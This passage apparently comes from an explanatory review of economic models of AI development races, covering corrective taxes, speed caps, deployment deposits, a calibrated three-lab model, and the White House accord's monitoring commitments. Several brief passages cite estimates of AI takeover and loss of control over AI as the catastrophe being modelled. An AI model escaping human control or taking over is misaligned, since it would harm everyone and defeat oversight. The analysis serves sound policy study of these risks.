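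*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for accepting much more risk. It compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today will eventually die, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives if it arrived in time. On this view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

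Bostrom considers only people who already exist. Including future generations can change the answer in either direction. Jones finds that if AI brings wealth but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future is given more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because many generations would enjoy the longer lives. I find that figure hard to believe, because it depends on AI being the only way to get those medical gains, and on a model that treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would reject that comparison, and that rejecting it could lower the acceptable risk.

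### Taxing a technology that might turn out to be safe

A government may not know whether a technology is dangerous at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology under this uncertainty. The firms in its model decide when to start using the technology and aren't racing to invent it.

In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, so the danger starts at about 1% a year. When it strikes, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back and go on suffering damage. Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of that damage. The best tax for an industry is

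yearly chance of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × present value of the damage that firms ignore

This is the counterpart of dC in the race. Suppose the damage in one industry would be four times its output every year and firms would bear half of it. They would then ignore damage worth two years' output every year. The interest rate is 4%, and the damage grows by 2.6% a year as the technology improves. The present value of the ignored damage is therefore 2/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 143 years of output. Multiplying by 1% and by one half gives a tax of 71% of the industry's output.

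If the technology improved by 3.8% a year, the same calculation would give a tax of five times the industry's output. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that it may be better to adopt a more promising technology more slowly, because its damage would grow faster and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. In their example, full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. The conclusion reverses for industries where the damage is smaller than the output.

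The paper assumes that adoption doesn't make a disaster more likely, as in the race where danger accrues every year. In that race it was better to hurry, because faster research could end the danger. Faster adoption only exposes more industries to the danger, so here it is better to wait.

People also learn about the risk as they wait. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls from 20% to about 8%. This lowers the tax, while the technology's growing power raises it. In the example with 2.6% growth, the tax falls from the start, by about 1.4% in the first year.

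A single tax rate for every industry delays adoption most where firms themselves would suffer from a disaster, and those may not be the industries where the public would suffer most. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation on social media, which might be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. They suggest letting low-risk industries adopt freely and keeping the technology out of the others until a fixed date. A tax on AI research would have the same problem if it applied the same rate to effort on a medical model and a hacking model.

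Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, recommend a limit instead of a tax. In their model a firm learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting, and the regulator doesn't know how much the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. The regulator sets a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Of all the schemes of charges and limits they consider, this one has the best worst-case result.

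The cap works because the firm is too eager, and the cap stops it from going faster than the regulator would. If the firm chooses to go slower, it is probably waiting for information that would also help society, so the regulator has no reason to penalise it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model only one firm, so their result doesn't show that a cap beats a tax in a race. In the running example, capping each firm's rate at 0.096 has the same effect as the $57.1 million tax when the government returns the revenue. The regulator still has to judge the danger to set a cap, since the right cap is the pace it would choose if it ran the firm itself.

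## How large is the correction in a calibrated AI race?

The running example shows how a shared danger changes the tax, but its figures don't describe AI developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a race between three AI companies, or labs, using figures from AI forecasters. The racing labs take 18 months to finish a stretch of development that would take almost six years if one rule limited research at all three. Gan doesn't propose a tax, but the model implies one of about 2.7% of a lab's stake for each month the lab finishes early.

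### The takeoff period

The race covers what forecasters call takeoff, the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. Gan takes the main figures from *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members' median estimates for the start of takeoff range from 2027 to 2030.

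Each lab chooses a research share, the fraction of its computing power that it uses to make models more capable. At full speed the research share is 50%, safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Progress accelerates because better models do better research, so the first half of the takeoff takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

A lab that halves its research share finishes in 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the lab's total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more computing power when it reaches each later stage.

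Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. A year of it cuts the danger of a given stage by almost two thirds. A lab that goes slower therefore has more knowledge when it reaches the dangerous stages, but it also spends longer with dangerous models. Gan calls the net reduction in danger "the value of a month".

Gan measures the value of a month of delay by adding up the monthly catastrophe rate over the whole takeoff. At full speed the total is 1.39, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe, since e^(−1.39) is 25%. A value of 8.3% means that one more month of delay lowers that total by 0.083. At full speed, the knowledge gained in an extra month removes 10.8% and the longer exposure adds back 2.6%, so the value is a little over 8%.

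### When a lab will accept delay

Suppose three labs are racing. If there is no catastrophe, each ends up with a business worth $500 billion, and one of them also wins a prize worth $1.5 trillion for commercial leadership. With equal chances of winning, each lab has an expected stake of $1 trillion. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three stakes.

Finishing first makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^k, and Gan sets k at 0.075. With that value, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

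The other quantities are N, the number of labs; r, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25%; and p, the prize's share of everything the labs could win together. In the example, p is a half.

A lab that waits one more month loses 0.25% of its stake because its payoff comes later. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. This drop loses the lab another 2.5% of its stake, or k(N − 1)p/N, because the prize is worth 1.5 times the stake. The total loss is 2.75% of the stake.

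In return, a catastrophe becomes less likely, but a lab that waits alone reduces only the third of the danger that comes from its own research. It accepts the delay if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75%. Multiplying both sides by three gives Gan's condition for a racing lab:

value of a month ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

Under a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab, all three slow down together. Nobody's odds of winning change, and the delay reduces all of the danger. The labs' joint interest therefore requires only

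value of a month ≥ r = 0.25%

The value of a month falls as labs slow down, so racing labs stop slowing down long before they would under the common rule. The table shows where they stop under each condition. In the second row, each lab counts all the danger its own research creates but still competes for the prize. In the third, a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't help a lab win it.

| | Value of a month at which labs stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
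|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all the danger they create | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Lottery for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% nearly halts research, but the labs still finish within six years because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in that time. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

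### Is the prize or the danger to blame?

Labs race too fast both because they compete for the prize and because they ignore the danger to their rivals. The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first.

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize on its own lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if labs first count all the danger they create, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

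The two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much safety benefit before it gives up a given private gain, including its chance at the prize. Removing either cause therefore also weakens the other, and the one removed first accounts for most of the combined effect.

The prize matters less if the research is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing lab then accepts delay when a month is worth 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 4%.

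| | 75% danger at full speed | 25% danger at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the gap closed if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part closed if labs first learn to count all the danger | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |
| Implied charge per month early | 2.7% | 0.5% |

### The charge that the model implies

The AI Futures Project lists taxes as a possible way to slow AI development but doesn't work one out. The charge in the last row is inferred from Gan's first-order condition and is not a result in the paper.

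Suppose the government takes a fraction q of a lab's stake for each month the lab finishes early. Waiting a month now saves the lab q, so a racing lab slows down until

value of a month = Nr + k(N − 1)p − Nq

The common rule stops where the value of a month is r. Setting the right-hand side equal to r gives

q = (N − 1)/N × (r + kp)

In the baseline, the charge for each month a lab finishes early is 2/3 × (0.25% + 3.75%), or about 2.7%. "Early" means before the date on which the labs would finish under the common rule. The charge must stop at that date, because if the government also paid a lab 2.7% for each month after it, the lab would do better to give up the prize and collect payments for years. With the charge in place, no lab gains by finishing early, so the charge raises no money.

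Almost all of the charge, 2.5 points, is for business stealing. The danger to rivals accounts for only 0.17 points, because the charge measures harm at the best attainable pace, where another month of delay makes little difference to safety.

In the example with $1 trillion stakes, the wait and the remaining danger reduce each stake to about $790 billion in today's money under the common rule. Finishing a month early would cost a lab about $21 billion. While the labs are racing, each stake is worth only about $240 billion, because it will probably be destroyed. A regulator who charged 2.7% of this lower value would set the charge at $6.4 billion, less than a third of the $21 billion.

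Smaller charges would achieve part of the correction. To hold the labs to the best pace that delays the finish by at most a year, the government would need to charge about 1.3% for each month before the new date. A charge of 1.8% could hold them to the 37-month pace in the table, at which the chance of catastrophe is 33%.

All of these charges are set only for the labs' joint interest, so they omit the earlier tax formula's two terms for outsiders. Even considering only themselves, the three labs would want to nearly stop research at a 75% danger.

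Counting outsiders' losses would justify an even slower pace but hardly a higher charge. A lab gains only 2.75% of its stake by finishing a month sooner, so a charge of 2.75% already removes its incentive to hurry. Any benefit to outsiders from getting AI sooner is a reason for a lower charge.

### More labs, open research and restraint by one lab

Each lab in Gan's model puts more into research when it has more rivals, as each firm does in Lee and Wilde's patent race. With two labs, each lab's research share is 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each puts everything into research except the 5% it keeps for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

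The implied charge rises only slightly, from 2.4% with two labs to 2.6% with four. An extra lab gives each of the others one more rival to take business from, but also makes each lab less likely to win the prize.

These results assume that the danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, more competition can lead each lab to do less research. Total danger still rises with each added lab in all the cases Gan calculates, which cover up to five labs.

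Gan finds that if every lab published all its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the common rule's pace without any charge. No lab could then get ahead of the others. Each lab's research would also advance all of them equally, so a lab deciding whether to speed up would weigh the full danger against the full gain.

The drawback of free imitation in Doraszelski's patent race was that each firm left the costly research to the other. This can't happen in Gan's model, because research there takes time and adds danger but requires no spending. The model also treats the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the risk that someone misuses published methods. Gan adds that real labs publish late, keep some work private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

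If one of the three labs slows down alone, cutting its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is a large reduction for one company to make, but only 27% of what the common rule achieves.

But the cautious lab would lose by it, and its rivals would gain. Gan's formulas imply that the lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. Its stake would lose about a fifth of its value, even though catastrophe is less likely, while each rival's stake would more than double. A short delay would hurt the lab much less. Waiting six weeks, the minimum length of the delay that Anthropic announced in November, would lower its odds against each rival by about 10%.

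A promise by all three labs to follow the common rule would have the same weakness, since each lab would gain by breaking it. Gan studies how to detect such cheating in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

### The White House accord

The US government already has an agreement with the leading companies, but it doesn't limit their speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

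Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no penalties, though its text says that it may make sense to put the steps into law over time.

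On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because every lab can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Making the four steps compulsory wouldn't change that.

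The accord could still make the race safer if the audits push labs to do more safety research. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs respond by racing faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. That drop is slightly larger than the one a single lab achieves by almost stopping. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%.

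If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would again speed up, which in Gan's calculations offsets between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, and Gan doesn't model how well the audits might work.

The AI Futures Project's proposals would limit speed directly. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish most of the safety research. In Gan's model, a research share of 5% at every lab cuts the chance of catastrophe to 40%, even if labs do no extra safety research.

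### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured the main inputs. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months, the 75% danger and the three companies "for the sake of example". It also guessed that strict safety regulation could cut the danger to 40%, and Gan uses that guess to work out how much safety research helps. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, also puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75%, but only if almost nobody tries to prevent it. He estimates a 7% risk under the most ambitious of his plans.

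In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Those figures aren't quite comparable to the model's danger at full speed, because the model starts from a world in which a full-speed takeoff is already happening. But if that danger is below about 12%, the model can't produce a 50% research share, because labs would choose a higher share even with no prize to compete for.

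Gan also assumes the speed of the race instead of predicting it. The paper sets racing labs' research share at 50%, then picks the value of k that makes them choose it. The finding that competition for the prize explains most of the racing therefore comes largely from this assumption. Impatience and indifference to rivals' danger can justify a value of only 0.75% a month, and Gan attributes the rest of the 8.3% to the prize.

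The 50% figure itself is reasonable. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, a research group, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers, which puts research at about 60% of the two combined.

The model's reason for the other half is harder to believe. Gan's labs earn nothing from serving customers, so only fear of catastrophe keeps them from spending more on research. Real companies also hold back because they need the revenue. If revenue explains part of their restraint, their desire to win must be stronger than Gan estimates, and the charge should be higher.

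In the lower-danger case, the charge falls from 2.7% to 0.5%, even though the charge formula doesn't contain the level of danger. It falls only because less frightened labs would race at 50% for a smaller reward, so Gan infers that speed matters less for winning the prize. The inferred k is about 0.01, which means that a lab a full year ahead of two level rivals would win 36% of the time instead of 33%. That is hard to reconcile with how much AI companies care about being first. If k is instead 0.075, the charge is 2.7% in both cases.

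If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of k makes 50% the labs' best choice. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more danger. At nine months, the exposure cost is 6.4% instead of 2.6%, while the benefit of extra knowledge hardly changes. This limit is a problem because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for takeoff length run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps k at 0.075 instead of refitting it, the labs in a nine-month takeoff race as fast as they can and finish in seven months.

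The common rule's 69 months also depend on computing power doubling every six months for almost six years. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about that fast and OpenAI's somewhat more slowly, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Neither can quadruple its spending every year indefinitely. Slower growth would make a research share of 0.06% even closer to a permanent halt. It would not change the charge for a given k, since the formula contains only the number of labs, the discount rate, the size of the prize and how much a head start helps to win it.

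The value of a head start is the most important of these to measure, and takeoff forecasts measure it only indirectly. A more direct measure would be how many customers a lab gains when it releases a better model, and how many it keeps once a rival catches up.

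## Does the tax still work when developers watch each other?

In the models so far, firms choose their effort once, as Gan's labs do when they fix their research shares. Real AI developers see each other's releases and can respond. A company that falls behind may speed up, give up or take more risks. A corrective tax can still work, but the right rate then depends on who is ahead and by how much.

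### Leaders and followers

Economists in the 1980s let one firm be ahead of another by dividing the invention into stages, with the prize going to the first firm to finish them all. Doraszelski (2003) describes how these models developed in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. In a 1983 model by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, luck plays no part, so a firm that is even slightly behind knows it will lose and quits immediately. Harris and Vickers (1987) made the length of each stage depend partly on luck. The follower then stays in the race but does less research than the leader, so it tends to fall further behind. Research is most intense while the firms are level, because whichever pulls ahead will probably win.

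In Doraszelski's own model, past research adds to a stock of knowledge, which can produce the discovery even if the firm spends nothing more. A leader can therefore reduce its effort, while a follower has to work to catch up. He solved the model numerically for about 1,400 combinations of assumptions. In half of them, each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the discovery rate. The follower then always spends more than the leader, and total spending is highest when the firms are far apart. In the other half, each unit of knowledge adds more than the last. The follower consistently outspends the leader in only 13% of those cases, and in 74% of them spending is highest when the firms are level, as in the older models.

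The more realistic pattern probably varies by industry. Doraszelski cites a study of disk drive makers in which firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate.

### A tax that depends on the gap

Suppose the invention in the running example takes two breakthroughs instead of one. The first firm to make both still wins the whole prize, and the prize and yearly research costs are unchanged. A firm's rate is now its chance per year of making its next breakthrough, and each firm can see how many breakthroughs its rival has made. The table's figures are for this extended example and do not come from a published paper. The best rates maximise the firms' combined profit, and the tax is in millions of dollars per unit of rate.

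| Position of the firm | Rate without a tax | Best rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two breakthroughs to go | 0.16 | 0.11 | 13.0 |
| One breakthrough ahead | 0.25 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| One breakthrough behind | 0.11 | 0.05 | 21.8 |
| Level, one breakthrough to go | 0.33 | 0.17 | 37.8 |

Without a tax, the firms behave as Harris and Vickers would predict. Both start at a rate of 0.16. When one makes a breakthrough, it speeds up to 0.25 and its rival slows to 0.11. If the rival catches up, both jump to 0.33.

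The tax on a firm equals what its next breakthrough would cost its rival. If the leader finishes the invention, the follower loses only $4.0 million, because it had little chance of winning. If the follower catches up, the leader's position loses $21.8 million in value, even though the follower hasn't won yet. The follower should therefore pay more than five times the leader's rate.

A single tax rate would distort the race. A rate of $37.8 million per unit, which is right for the final sprint, would make a follower quit, because catching up would be worth less to it than the tax. A rate of $4.0 million would hardly slow the final sprint.

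A government would find it hard to defend taxing the follower more heavily than the leader, but it might not need to if the technology is dangerous. If only the leader's progress adds to the danger, the leader's charge for danger could easily exceed the follower's charge for business stealing.

### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far a dangerous technology will advance rather than how soon someone will finish it. Two firms develop the technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The catastrophe rate depends on the leader's technology and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

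When two firms are level and one stops, the other will permanently raise its profits if it continues a little longer, but it may lose everything in a catastrophe. Continuing is worthwhile only while the proportional growth in its profit exceeds the catastrophe rate.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology can't pass the point where those two rates are equal, provided each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too, so it doesn't have to fear that stopping will put it at a disadvantage. They also prove that the technology will always get at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started.

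In one example, firms compete for shares of a market. Each firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows at 30% per year of its own development. The catastrophe rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40% per year of development, so it equals 0.2e^(0.4x), where x is the number of years a firm has spent on development.

A contest weight, w, determines how much a lead is worth. If w is zero, the firms always split the market equally. If w is 1, a firm with a one-year lead gets 73% of it. A firm that pulls ahead from a tie gains market share at a proportional rate of w/2, so the ceiling on the technology is

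x = ln((0.3 + w/2)/0.2)/0.4

The ceiling is 1.0 years without rivalry and 3.5 years when w is 1. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these figures, both firms continue to the ceiling. The extra two and a half years raise the chance of catastrophe from 22% to 78%, and neither firm gains market share. Both would be better off stopping at 1.0 years.

Even so, the danger restrains these firms far more than it did the firms in the running example, whose rivals would carry on regardless.

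### A tax that rises with the technology

Fudenberg and Koh don't consider taxes, but their stopping rule implies which taxes would lower the ceiling. The results below are inferences from that rule for the example with w = 1.

A 25% tax on all profits would make them smaller but leave their growth rate at 0.8, so firms would still stop at 3.5. Firms in this model have no research costs to deduct, so the tax is neutral without the deduction it needed in the patent race.

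The tax lowers the ceiling only if it takes a larger share of profit as the technology advances. Suppose a firm keeps a fraction e^(−0.2x) of its profit, so the tax takes 18% at x = 1 and 33% at x = 2. After-tax profit then grows at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the ceiling falls to ln(0.6/0.2)/0.4, or about 2.7.

| Tax | Growth of profit after tax, at a tie | Ceiling | Chance of catastrophe | Share of profit taken at the ceiling |
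|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3.5 | 78% | 0% |
| 25% at every level | 0.8 | 3.5 | 78% | 25% |
| Firm keeps e^(−0.2x) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 63% | 42% |
| Firm keeps e^(−0.5x) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 22% | 40% |

The tax in the last row cancels the gain from taking market share, so the firms stop where they would jointly choose to. It takes about the same share of their profits as the weaker tax above it, but it rises more steeply, so a firm loses more by going further.

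These taxes account only for the firms' interests. If a catastrophe also did outsiders as much harm as the two businesses are worth at the start, and outsiders gained nothing from the technology, the research should never begin. A tax that let firms keep e^(−0.6x) would be enough to stop them from starting. As in Gan's race, the harm to outsiders justifies stopping much sooner but requires only a slightly higher tax.

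The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If the danger lasted, for example because companies kept running a dangerous model, a firm couldn't escape it by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm would then compare its profit growth with the yearly increase in the catastrophe rate divided by the sum of the interest rate and the catastrophe rate. A severe but constant danger wouldn't restrain the firm at all, and a higher level of danger could prolong the race, because firms that will probably lose everything anyway have little to lose by continuing.

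With a 10% interest rate, the lasting danger in this example could never outweigh profit growth of 0.4 or more. Untaxed firms, with profit growth of 0.8, would never stop. Neither would firms under the weaker of the two rising taxes, which would still leave them with profit growth of 0.6. The stronger tax would stop firms at 1.0, as before.

### Slow news and distrust

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. Until it finds out, it keeps advancing, and the firm that stopped loses profits while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a catastrophe rate of 1 a year, which gives an ongoing race a 63% chance of ending in disaster within a year. The present value of each firm's expected profits is ten times its current yearly profit if both stop now, but only 1.2 times if both race forever.

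Despite that difference, both firms may race until disaster if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. They may also both stop, but neither will stop if it expects the other to race. The 15-year threshold is long because the danger is extreme. At a catastrophe rate of 0.6, it would be seven years.

When the delay in news is shorter than the limit, the firms eventually stop. Each would prefer the other to stop first, because the last to stop keeps a small lead. As the delay gets shorter, that lead shrinks, and so does the time they spend waiting for each other to stop.

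A tax would also make slow news less harmful. In the example with a 15-year limit, profit grows at 50% a year with a firm's own technology. By the paper's formula, a tax that cut this rate to 30% would extend the limit to almost 32 years.

Distrust does more damage. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In the example, trust has to be very low for this to happen. With immediate news, a chance of about 5% that the rival is willing to stop is enough to rule out certain disaster.

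If firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, shortening the delay can make them less likely to stop. Suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes more than 28 months on average, the firms can still agree on a date and stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, waiting is safe enough that each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof, so neither ever stops. Below 7 months, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow. In this example, a government that cut the delay from 30 months to 15 would therefore remove any chance that the firms stop.

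### Pausing instead of stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can slow down, pause and resume, rather than only race or stop forever. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and development is dangerous only when the leading firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. Firms can avoid the danger by advancing at the same pace as safety research, as Amodei proposed in September.

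Whether firms race or keep pace with safety depends on how dangerous it is to go faster. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit rises at a rate of 2 with its own technology and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the catastrophe rate is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety, the firms race when that rate is below 0.5. Above 1, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen. Both firms would prefer the slower pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

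In the slower equilibrium, a leader that isn't too far beyond safety eventually waits for its rival to catch up, and they then advance together. The leader waits because advancing further beyond safety would endanger its own profits, and because its rival will slow down too once the two are level. In the 1980s, economists who studied patent races expected the leader to pull further ahead.

A tax would then only have to stop firms from expecting a race that neither of them wants. If firms kept e^(−0.4x) of their profits, the lower boundary would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and the upper one from 1 to 0.8. At a catastrophe rate of 0.9, all-out racing and slowing down would both be equilibria without the tax, but all-out racing would not be an equilibrium with it.

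Secrecy makes the slower pace harder to maintain. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, firms will keep to the safe pace only if the delay before release is no longer than a certain limit. If the delay is longer, a firm can gain enough of a lead in secret to make speeding up worthwhile, even though a race would follow.

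### Racing to deploy first

The risk of a shared catastrophe may not restrain firms at all when someone is about to release a dangerous system. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players that are each ready to deploy a highly capable AI. If one holds back, the other will deploy.

Suppose deployment costs $20 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first firm to deploy wins $60 billion. If it is not, the catastrophe costs each firm $400 billion, whichever of them caused it. The firm that deploys can expect 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 400 − 20, a loss of $52 billion. A firm that holds back while its rival deploys can expect a loss of 0.2 × 400, or $80 billion. Deploying is therefore better by $28 billion, despite its expected loss.

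If the catastrophe cost each firm $4 trillion instead, deploying would still be better by $28 billion. Each firm faces the same expected loss whichever one deploys, so the loss cancels out of the comparison. They will deploy for any prize above $25 billion. A firm with no rival would need a prize of at least $125 billion to deploy, and the two firms together would need $225 billion. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which firms deploy despite expecting a loss.

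A tax that both firms paid whichever of them deployed would cancel out in the same way. To restrain them, a charge has to fall on the firm that deploys. Tan proposes a deposit that a firm would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe followed. Assuming that the chance of losing the deposit equals the chance that the system is unsafe, he calculates that the deposit should be twice what a catastrophe would cost each firm. Here that is $800 billion, and a firm would then wait until the prize reached $225 billion. Tan concedes that nobody could post so much against a global catastrophe, but even a smaller deposit would make firms wait for a larger prize. That prize would still be too low for society, because his calculation leaves out harm to everyone except the two racers.

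Sharing the prize also works. If the loser received 44% of it, firms would again wait until the prize was worth $225 billion. Tan's equations imply that a tax would have to take 89% of the prize to have the same effect if the government kept the money. Each dollar paid to the loser narrows the gap between winning and losing by two dollars, because the winner gives it up and the loser gains it.

The danger cancels out because Tan assumes that a firm can't prevent any of it by holding back. In Gan's race, a lab that slows down removes the danger its own research creates. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too, which ends the danger. Tan's assumption seems reasonable for the last days of a close race but less so for the years before them, when a company's caution can still reduce the danger.

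Mistrust of a rival's safety can make a firm even more eager to deploy first. Suppose a firm believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and that its rival's has only a 75% chance. Deploying first would then save it an expected $20 billion by avoiding the rival's extra risk, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment even if the prize is worth nothing. In this case, a worse catastrophe would make the firm more eager to deploy first.

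Tan is also less optimistic about monitoring than Fudenberg and Koh. He argues that a leader who can see that its rival is far behind will take time to make its system safe, but a follower who sees that the leader is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe one. Monitoring could therefore hurt when a rival is about to win, though it helps when it shows that a rival has stopped.

### How people behave in a race

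All these models assume that firms calculate carefully. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of online participants play rival technology companies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it.

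A winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. This risk resembles a charge on a firm's own dangerous actions.

The 338 participants in the analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They were not significantly more careful at 90% than at 60%, though the researchers had predicted before the experiment that they would be. The researchers had also expected people's general attitude to risk to matter, but it didn't.

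The drop between 10% and 60% is weak evidence that penalties work, because the researchers added the 10% version later and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the group that faced a 60% risk.

People's choices were more clearly linked to their rivals' behaviour. If a player's rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were more than twice as high. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, but the result fits a race in which neither side wants to be the only careful one.

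The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

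The experiment also leaves out the shared danger, because a player who lost the race couldn't suffer a setback. In a race where a catastrophe would hurt everyone, Fernández Domingos and Han's participants would have had one less reason to let their rivals win.

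## Could taxing AI research make it more dangerous?

A firm in a patent race decides only how hard to work, but an AI developer also decides how much of its work goes into safety. A tax can therefore change safety's share of the work as well as the total amount. If developers respond by cutting safety more than speed, the tax could make a catastrophe more likely. Gan's calibrated model of the race couldn't show this effect because it fixes safety research at 5% of each lab's computing power.

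### Cutting corners to win

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

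Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team also adds danger to the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

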